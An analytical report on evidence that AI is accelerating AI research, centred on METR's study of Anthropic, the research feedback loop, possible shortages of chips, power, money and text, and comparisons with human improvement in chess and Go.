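AI has begun to do some of the research that produces better methods. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied the company's records of test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

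METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR also drew on unpublished evidence in judging that the pace had roughly doubled, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

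METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the present speed-up. On a simple reading, if Anthropic is now improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would be only about 1.2 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

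Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, said it was hard to tell exactly how much, and argued that publishing the causes would show others how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's contribution.

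Some evidence about AI's role is public. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that eight times as much code would still imply that researchers get more than twice as much done overall, if the code is as good and as concise as before. This is Kwa's personal view, and some colleagues disagree with it.

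Employees' estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These numbers come from interviews and informal Slack polls. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already recommended that the company survey more people and change how it framed the questions.

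AI mostly assists human researchers and does not yet replace them. Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that by August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year. METR understood that AI could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

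### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

The outside estimates above can illustrate the argument. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold a year. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of that growth into one, which is 900-fold. If training compute still grows only fivefold, better methods must supply the other 180-fold, so researchers must improve methods about 2.9 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

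But researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and a company has no more computing power for experiments than it would have had anyway, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of the labour. Making discovery 2.9 times as fast then takes about eight times as much labour. Cotra adds an allowance for good ideas getting harder to find and estimates roughly ten times as much, with wide uncertainty. This is close to the employees' own figure of 12, although a wide range and an informal poll can easily agree by chance.

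### Is AI the cause, or just more spending?

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to Naam. Their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI. Their finding is compatible with METR's finding about compute, because METR ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute, and Anthropic could still have spent more on experiments, staff or data.

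Experiments may matter most. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong reason to buy them more computing power. Tadepalli uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, improving methods 2.9 times as fast takes about seven times as much labour if research compute stays on its previous trend. If research compute rises in proportion to labour, each needs to rise only 2.9-fold. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and multiplying this by METR's 80% puts AI's share at about 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half.

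The two shares partly reflect different ways of counting. When two inputs multiply each other, removing either would undo much of the gain, so no single division of the credit is correct. If Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI also indirectly caused that spending. Tadepalli does not deny the acceleration itself. Rodriguez says Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

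Other critics offer explanations in which AI plays little part. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when its AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic had no such jump in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025. Perhaps both companies got the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic got it later. Rodriguez reports that Ord thinks Claude Mythos gained a one-off improvement from an unusually large training run, and that allowing for this reduces the speed-up to about 1.4. Earlier in 2026, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times more to use than previous models, which suggests it is about five times larger. Todd did not think at the time that a research feedback loop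 was the cause.

These alternatives fit the public scores fairly well. But METR saw internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute that the critics didn't have, and still attributed most of the present speed-up to AI. In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson raises another possibility, that the same figures might reflect diminishing returns to money and hardware. If Anthropic had to more than double its inputs to double its pace, each unit of input was producing less progress than before.

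### When the loop grows and when it fades

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, but this feedback loop doesn't guarantee that progress keeps accelerating. Suppose AI made every researcher ten times as productive and then never helped any more than that. Progress would speed up at first. But researchers would use up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement would take more work and the pace would drift back towards its old rate. The faster pace lasts only if AI's contribution keeps growing.

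Davidson describes the outcome with a single number, *r*:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

An *r* of 2 means that each doubling of the total research effort so far doubles the efficiency of AI software twice. Now suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, with twice as many workers to do it. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

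| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |

If the value is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of research, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. If it is below 1, difficulty grows faster and the loop fades. This simplifies real research, where people still do much of the work. AIs doing research would also have to share a fixed supply of chips with their own experiments, which slows the loop.

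The dispute over inputs therefore affects the forecast as well as the explanation of past gains. If methods have been improving sixfold a year while research inputs tripled each year, *r* is about 1.6 and the loop could sustain itself. If inputs grew tenfold a year, *r* is about 0.8 and the loop would fade. The more of the recent acceleration Imas and Garicano can trace to spending, the weaker the case that AI could sustain that acceleration without the spending.

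Methods that work only at large scale create a further problem. In recent years, companies have used new methods in bigger and bigger training runs, which made the methods look more valuable than they would have with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson corrects for this by asking how well the 2026 methods would do with only 2025's compute. In the made-up example, this lowers the efficiency gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks such an effect is too small to seriously slow the loop. Still, it would lower an estimated *r* of 1.2 to about 0.9, so it could change the outcome if the true value is close to 1. AI companies could largely settle this by publishing the measurements, as Davidson urges.

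METR looked for anything that might stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, including shortages of data, new ideas, or compute for training and experiments, and found no significant obstacle. It was not confident in this conclusion, which had changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail, according to extracts that thezvi published.

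## Could chips, power, money or data run short?

METR found nothing likely to stop Anthropic's progress within a year, but the trends behind that progress can't continue for long. Training compute has grown fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest training run in ten years would use almost ten million times as much compute as today's. People who expect AI progress to stall argue that some input will run short well before then. How much a shortage matters depends on when it comes and whether developers can find a substitute.

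### Chips

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further recently, but the evidence is too weak to distinguish a real slowdown from a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

If the computing power used by the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the world's total AI computing power grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share doubles every year. If that share were 10% today, it would be 20% after one year, 40% after two, 80% after three and 100% after about 3.3 years. From then on, the largest run could grow no faster than the supply of chips.

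The 10% figure is an illustration and is probably too high. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 and have sold many more since, so a training run that filled Colossus 2 would use well under 7.5% of the total. If the starting share is 3% rather than 10%, the limit is about five years away.

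A company also needs chips for experiments and for serving its customers, so its total computing power matters more than the size of its largest training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. Much of the rest probably ran recommendation systems, image generators and smaller companies' models.

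The leaders can therefore grow faster than the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share of what it makes. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples every year. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. To keep quadrupling after that, they would need world spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year.

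The fast early growth also had a cause that can't repeat. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch quickly to AI chips, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. Once AI uses most of that capacity, further growth will require new factories. Supply is also fragile because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

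However, developers are getting more work out of each chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Even if a shortage slowed training, developers might therefore still be able to run a great many agents.

### Training time

Developers achieved part of the fivefold growth by training models for longer. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Without that increase, training compute would have grown about 3.6-fold a year.

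Longer runs stop paying at some point, because a developer who starts a run commits to the chips and methods available that day. A company that wants to finish a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better technology. In a simple version of this trade-off, chips and methods together improve by a factor *g* each year, and a run of *d* years delivers effective compute proportional to

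d × g^(−d)

A training run delivers the most when its length in years, *d*, equals 1 / ln *g*, where *g* is the combined yearly improvement in methods and chips. Epoch AI assumed that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, which makes *g* about 4 and the best length 8.6 months. A run of 18 months would deliver about 30% less. On the current trend, training runs reach the limit around May 2027, though the plausible dates range from August 2025 to September 2029.

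Faster algorithmic progress lowers the limit on run length. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the best length is under six months. Developers would stop early because better methods keep arriving, so reaching this limit is hardly a sign of stagnation. But it does put more pressure on chip supply. Once runs stop getting longer, a developer who wants to stay on the fivefold trend has to use five times as many chips (or their equivalent) each year, rather than 3.6 times as many.

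### Power and buildings

AI data centres can now draw 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses at peak demand, according to Stanford HAI. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so companies have already begun or planned most of the data centres that will open by 2028.

Those plans suggest that growth will slow somewhat. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the record would rise from Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100 equivalents to 6 million by January 2028, but Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by then. Unless another company builds a bigger site, the doubling time over that period will be about 11 months. Developers can partly make up for this by spreading one training run over several sites.

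Electricity is a bigger problem for the industry as a whole. OpenAI's power capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, while its computing power rose from about 100,000 H100 equivalents to 1.7 million. Each gigawatt supported about a third more computing every year. If that continues, and the world's AI computing keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, power needs will grow about 1.9-fold a year. That would take them from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to roughly 700 by the end of 2030, compared with the 500 or so that the whole United States now uses on average.

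So the chip trend probably can't last until 2030 at its present rate. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI lowered its first projections for 2030 because they implied an unreasonable demand for power. In its revised middle scenario, the largest cluster of chips still costs $200 billion by 2030, and shortages of power and chips slow investment growth to 20% a year only after 2030.

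Voters may slow construction sooner. Candidates who wanted to slow data centre construction won both federal and state races in the American midterm elections of November 2026, according to *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* in The New Indian Express. Companies can move a project to a friendlier state or country, but construction takes two years, so moving delays the project by a good part of a chip generation.

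### Money

The cost of training a leading model has risen about 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Together, these imply that training compute grows about fivefold a year (3.5 × 1.49), which fits the other trends.

The same arithmetic works for the industry. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) has been growing about 70% a year at the five largest cloud companies. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49, the yearly growth in computing power per dollar, gives 2.5, the yearly growth in chip sales measured by computing power. Spending accounts for more than half of that growth in logarithmic terms. If spending levelled off, the computing power sold would still grow by about half each year.

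Spending has not levelled off yet. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Epoch AI puts all AI capital spending in 2026 at close to a trillion dollars, almost 1% of world output. Four more years of 70% growth would bring it to over $8 trillion in 2030, around 6% of world output. It is hard to see who would pay for that unless AI had already made the world economy grow much faster.

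The companies can no longer pay for the expansion from their ordinary business. The cash their operations bring in has been growing about 23% a year, a third as fast as their capital spending. In the latest twelve months, Fitzgerald's four companies had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year before. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more in the third quarter than they took in. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle together sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year.

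Whether revenue can support this depends on how long the equipment stays useful. Google says about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last seven to 40. If the industry spends a trillion dollars in one year with the same split, and the buildings last 20 years, it has to earn about $125 billion a year, after paying for power and staff, to recover that investment. If better chips make the servers obsolete after three years, the figure is about $235 billion. Each further year of spending adds to the amount the industry has to earn annually.

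Demand is growing fast. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter from a year earlier, and that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. But cloud revenue is weaker evidence of demand than it looks, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies and pay partly with investors' money. Some of the revenue therefore depends on the same optimism as the spending.

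That optimism faltered in November, when American shares fell 10% from their October peak and investors questioned whether the spending could last (Nazareth, 2026, *S&P 500 falls 10% from record, entering correction as AI trade unravels*). A funding crisis is probably the most likely way for compute growth to slow sharply within a couple of years. Even then, the slowdown would take time because companies have already promised to buy so much. Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September.

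### Human text

Pretraining needs text written by people, but training sets have grown 2.4 times larger each year, and the amount people write doesn't grow that fast. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2026 (Fortune, 2024). A revised version, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

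One estimate of the supply of training text starts from Google's index, which holds around 250 billion web pages with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that makes about 440 trillion tokens, and allowing for uncertainty in each number raises the median estimate to 510 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, but a model can usefully train on the same text several times, which brings the total to about 300 trillion usable tokens. The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and would reach 330 trillion after four years of growing 2.4-fold a year.

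The size of the web is very uncertain, but at that growth rate, four times as much text would last only about a year and a half longer.

The forecast period has begun, and leading models have already used a substantial fraction of the available text, according to *q0* (2026). Yet the limit may be some way off. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a model would need the whole stock of text if it were trained with about 5 × 10^28 operations. That is 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, one of the largest known training runs, and over 500 times what most of the 2026 Claude models used. The comparison holds only for models that balance size against data. Many companies train smaller models on more text so that they are cheaper to run, which uses up the text sooner.

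Developers can also learn more from the same text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) achieved the same results with about a fifth of the text by combining several separately trained models and using stronger safeguards against memorising. *q0* reports a 13-fold saving. At the growth rate above, a fivefold saving delays running out of text by about two years and a 13-fold saving by about three. However, the fivefold result comes from experiments with 200 million tokens, about a fifty-thousandth of a large training set in 2024. The trend in those experiments suggests that the saving persists at larger scales, but extrapolating that far is uncertain.

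Synthetic text, which AI models write, makes human text go further but doesn't replace it, at least in pretraining. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes experiments with more than 1,000 small models. When a third of the training text was web text that a model had reworded and the rest was ordinary web text, models reached the same loss five to ten times faster than with ordinary web text alone. Reworded text alone was no better than ordinary text, and textbook-style synthetic text alone was clearly worse.

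Reinforcement learning avoids the data shortage more completely, because a model can train on its own attempts at problems. But this training requires environments, which are sets of problems with a way to score the answers. By September 2025, Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year, according to a press report that Epoch AI cites.

Developers can therefore largely make up for a shortage of text with money and engineering, most easily in work that can be checked, such as programming and mathematics. A shortage might barely slow progress in those fields but still hold it back in work such as management or teaching, where good results take longer to recognise.

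### Export controls and voluntary delays

Governments and companies can also restrict inputs on purpose. American export controls ban the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but LaC News24 noted that at the start of November 2026 they did not stop those companies from using such chips remotely. Some banned chips still reach China. Epoch AI found trade records consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion worth there through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

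That is well under 1% of a year's AI capital spending, so smuggling matters more to Chinese developers than to the world total. Export controls probably do little to slow the most advanced developers, which are American. As long as demand exceeds supply, a chip that can't go to China goes to another buyer. The controls can therefore affect which country leads and by how much, but they leave the world's supply of computing power roughly the same.

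Voluntary delays directly slow the leading AI developers, but so far they have been short. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve safety and security. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a new one for AI research.

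Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic may therefore lose its lead, but the delay matters less for the field. If Anthropic were two weeks ahead of its nearest rival, its six-week pause would delay the date when a company first reaches a given level of capability by only two weeks, compared with about six weeks if every developer paused that long.

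A longer halt would need a law or an agreement among rivals. Amodei has called for rules that would block the training of models above certain capability levels unless safety improves to match. He also says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so such rules would have to cover more than one country to have a lasting effect.

### If compute slows but methods keep improving

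*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon, using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Under OpenAI's forecasts, a one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies.

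These delays are long because the main version of the model assumes that better methods come only from experiments, which need computing power. Algorithmic progress therefore slows along with the supply of chips, and extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. The dates are also based on the old doubling time of seven months, and METR's November estimate is roughly half that.

The table updates the comparison, starting from a horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months. It shows how long the horizon takes to reach 2,000 hours, about one working year. The middle column assumes that methods keep improving sixfold a year and that the horizon's growth rate depends on how fast effective compute grows. The last column uses Whitfill and colleagues' assumption.

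| Yearly growth in training compute | Methods keep improving sixfold | Methods slow along with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold (present trend) | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 2.5-fold (as fast as chip sales) | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.49-fold (spending levels off) | 2.9 years | 7.5 years |

The middle column is optimistic, because researchers need computing power to test ideas. The last column is probably too pessimistic if AI has begun to do a useful share of the research, as METR's study of Anthropic suggests. If spending stayed level, companies would also keep adding new chips to the ones they have, so for some years their total computing power would grow faster than 1.49-fold.

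As the bottom row shows, if spending stopped growing now, AI would reach a 2,000-hour horizon about one year late or more than five years late, depending on whether researchers could keep finding better methods with fewer new chips than they had expected. Reaching that horizon would not by itself mean human-level AI.

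## Can people improve as fast?

Premise 2 says that AI gets better at useful work faster than people do. METR's time horizons can't test this directly, because they measure tasks by how long skilled people take and assume that people's speed stays constant. If every programmer became twice as fast overnight, a 27-hour task would become a 13.5-hour task, and the best model's horizon would halve even though the model had not changed. To stop the horizon growing, people would have to double their speed every 3.6 months. A gain of 2% a year, roughly the recent growth in American output per hour, would offset about three days of AI progress each year.

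That comparison covers a short period and mostly one kind of work. IQ tests and school records go back much further but cover only people. Chess and Go ratings cover both people and programs, on the same scale, over decades.

### Test scores and schooling

Average scores on IQ tests rose through most of the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites two large reviews that put the rise at about three points a decade. At that rate, scores would rise about 30 points in a century, and a person with an average score at the end would rank at roughly the 98th percentile of the original population.

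The rise has since slowed or reversed in several countries. In Norway, where the army tests nearly all young men, the average score rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989, according to the American magazine Reason. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg, 2019) describes a comparison of brothers that found the same rise and fall within families. Brothers have the same parents, so both changes must have come from something in the environment, not from genetic change in the population.

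Higher scores may not mean greater general ability, though. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, examined the Norwegian army's test, which has stayed the same since 1954. Scores rose mainly on puzzles about patterns of figures, and later fell mainly on vocabulary and arithmetic. Neither trend seems to reflect much change in general mental ability, but people's particular skills evidently respond to their surroundings within a few decades.

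Schooling has grown more steadily. The economists Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee estimate that the world's adults had an average of about three years of schooling in 1950 and about eight in 2010, a gain of about one year every twelve years. This can't go on indefinitely, because each extra year in school is a year not spent working.

### Chess and Go ratings

Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, which depend on their results against other rated players. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

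1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points means the stronger player should take ten points for every one the opponent takes.

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that the best human chess rating rose from 2,720 in 1985 to 2,872 in 2013, a gain of 152 points in 28 years. The best publicly available program covered about the same range in four years, from 2002 to 2006. By August 2025 the top human rating had fallen to 2,839, while the program Stockfish 17 was above 3,600, according to *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*. Under the Elo rating formula, the top human would score about one point in 80 games against Stockfish.

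Go programs improved far more abruptly. In 2015, Crazy Stone, a leading program, had a rating just below 2,000, while the best people were at about 3,800. Two years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The human record is below 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. Part of the jump came from DeepMind having much more computing power than Crazy Stone's users.

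Elo ratings only compare players with one another, so they can drift as the pool of players changes. Programs also now earn their ratings mostly against other programs. Judging individual moves avoids these problems. Bilalić and colleagues used Stockfish to grade 11.6 million chess moves from 1985 to 2021, half by leading players and half by their opponents. The top 20 players improved slowly, with no period of especially rapid gains. From the mid-1990s to 2010, the share of their moves that matched the engine's choice rose by only around 2%.

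The best players under 20 did improve suddenly, around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet gave them strong opponents and huge collections of games. The record age for becoming a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, fell from 15 years and 6 months in 1958 to 12 years and 7 months by 2002. It has fallen by only three months since. Better teaching can evidently save a gifted child several years, but most of that gain came quickly and little more has followed.

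### What people learn from a stronger machine

Go offers the clearest evidence of people improving faster. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues graded more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, the program KataGo picked its own best move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after its move and after the professional's. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so if KataGo's move would win 52% of the time and the professional's 50%, the professional scores 98.

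The quality of human moves in Go barely changed for 66 years. It then rose sharply after AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and superhuman programs became available the following year. Familiar moves improved by 0.60 points on average, and novel moves (the first in each game to depart from every earlier recorded game) improved by 1.11. Before AlphaGo, a novel move scored 0.61 points worse than a familiar one at the same stage of the game. Afterwards, it scored only 0.09 points worse.

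Players seem to have learned principles that they could apply in unfamiliar positions, rather than just memorising the programs' moves. When Shin and colleagues removed the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also showed it, even though 99% of games no longer matched any recorded sequence by move 21.

A comparison of before and after can't prove that the programs caused the change, but other evidence suggests they did. Bilalić and colleagues describe a study of Korean players who had no access to the new programs during their military service. These players did not improve significantly, while players with access did. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reports no improvement after the release of Crazy Stone, which was weaker than the professionals, so top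 players apparently needed to learn from a program stronger than themselves.

Choi and colleagues also measured how fast professionals learned. Before February 2017, when the first superhuman program became public, each opening move professionals made lowered their chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, the gap was about 30% smaller on average. Moves improved by 0.007 points a quarter before the release and by about 0.123 after it. Closing the whole gap would have taken 88 years at the old rate and five at the new one.

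The gains levelled off in less than two years, according to Bilalić and colleagues. In chess, the neural-network engines of the late 2010s brought the top players no visible improvement, perhaps because those players had already been training with engines far stronger than themselves. Training with superhuman programs seems to produce one burst of catching up, after which even stronger programs add little.

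In July 2026 the world's top Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start, worth about 18.5 points (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). He chose that handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). Three games are not much evidence, since a player with a 35% chance in each game would win such a series 28% of the time, and Shin was not confident of repeating the result. The commentator Park Jung-sang thought that without ten years of learning from AI, even three stones would have been difficult. If Park is right, those ten years were worth at least one stone to the world's best player, but he still needed a two-stone head start.

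### Copies and classrooms

When the first superhuman Go program became public, anyone who downloaded it could use its full strength that day, but each professional player had to study it to learn from it. Those under 27 gained 0.27 percentage points more per opening move than older players. Professionals could pass on what they had learned only by teaching it.

The same difference applies to ordinary work. A company can train a model once, run thousands of copies at the same time and replace them all within months. A person takes around twenty years to raise and educate, and the next person starts from nothing. Suppose a country found a much better way to teach and used it for every child born from 2026 on. The first of them would start work around 2046. If careers last 40 years, people taught this way would not make up half the workforce until around 2066.

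People have some advantages here too. They learn from their work every day, whereas a model's copies mostly keep the same abilities until the developer trains a new version. People also make different mistakes from one another, so a hundred accountants can catch each other's errors, while a hundred copies of one model may all make the same one. Once the developer fixes that error, though, the fix reaches every copy.

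Biology offers no quick way to catch up. In 2019, the geneticist Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated that choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score for IQ from a round of fertility treatment would raise a child's expected IQ by about 2.5 points, less than average scores once rose in a decade (the Flynn effect). The child would start work in the late 2040s. Brain implants have let paralysed people control computers, but have not made healthy people better at skilled work. Gene editing for intelligence would need years of trials before the first children were born.

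### If AI is a tool

Even if all of this is true, it may compare the wrong things. Human brains have changed little in thousands of years, but human achievement has grown enormously through writing, machines, schools and firms. Few people can multiply large numbers in their heads, and it rarely matters because they have calculators. If AI is another such tool, people can do more as it improves. In one experiment that Bilalić and colleagues cite, ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on their tasks by 40% and improved the quality of their work by 18%.

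This shows that a person with AI outperforms a person without it. For wages, the relevant comparison is between a person with AI and AI alone. Suppose AI alone scores 60 on some job and a person using it scores 85, so the person adds 25 points. A few years later, AI alone scores 95 and a person using it scores 97. The person gets better results than before, but an employer would lose only two points by using AI without the person.

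Chess went through this sequence. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted games in which each player could consult a computer. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of both grandmasters with computers and strong programs playing alone. The amateurs were unusually good at directing the programs and judging which one to trust. At the time, the best public programs were about as strong as the best human players.

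Teams of people and chess engines seem to have kept some advantage over engines alone into the early 2010s, though their tournaments were too rare to show exactly when it ended. People therefore added something for perhaps ten years after machines caught up with them. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines, nearly every top-level game now ends in a draw, and a person who overrules the engine usually makes the move worse.

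That period may have been long because chess programs improved slowly, by about 40 rating points a year from 2002 to 2025. If people stop being useful once a program is 300 points ahead, then at that rate they would remain useful for seven and a half years after the program passes them. Go programs gained more than 3,000 points in about two years, and at that rate people would remain useful for less than three months. How long people remain useful partners therefore depends partly on how fast the machine is improving when it passes them.

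People would probably stay useful in most jobs for longer than they did in chess. In chess, both players see the whole board, the rules define winning, and choosing a good move is the entire task. In a job, a person may know what a client wants, have access to a building, or have the legal authority to sign a document. None of these requires being smarter than the AI. Narayanan's expectation that AI will amplify people could therefore hold in many jobs, even though it stopped holding in chess. But some of these advantages last only as long as employers withhold information, access or authority from AI systems, and an employer can grant those much faster than anyone can train a person.

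## Is there a ceiling near the human level?

Premise 3 is that nothing known stops AI's improvement at or below the human level. It is easy to confuse with the claims that AI has no ceiling at all and that no ceiling is visible yet. AI almost certainly has a ceiling, since computers need energy and space, and nothing can play chess better than perfectly. No ceiling is visible yet on most measures, but that only describes the evidence so far. The economic argument depends on AI matching a skilled person at nearly all paid work, so a ceiling well above that level would not affect it.

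### Brains, chess and Go

Human ability developed under limits that don't apply to computers. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, an adult brain runs on about 20 watts, and its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second. At that speed, a signal takes a little over a millisecond to cross the brain, in which time a signal in an optical fibre travels about 250 kilometres. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. If machine ability levels off, it would be a coincidence for that to happen right at the human level.

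The comparison shows that machines can be bigger and faster than brains, but that doesn't guarantee they will be cleverer. An elephant's brain, for example, is more than three times the size of a person's. Games give more direct evidence because they measure ability itself.

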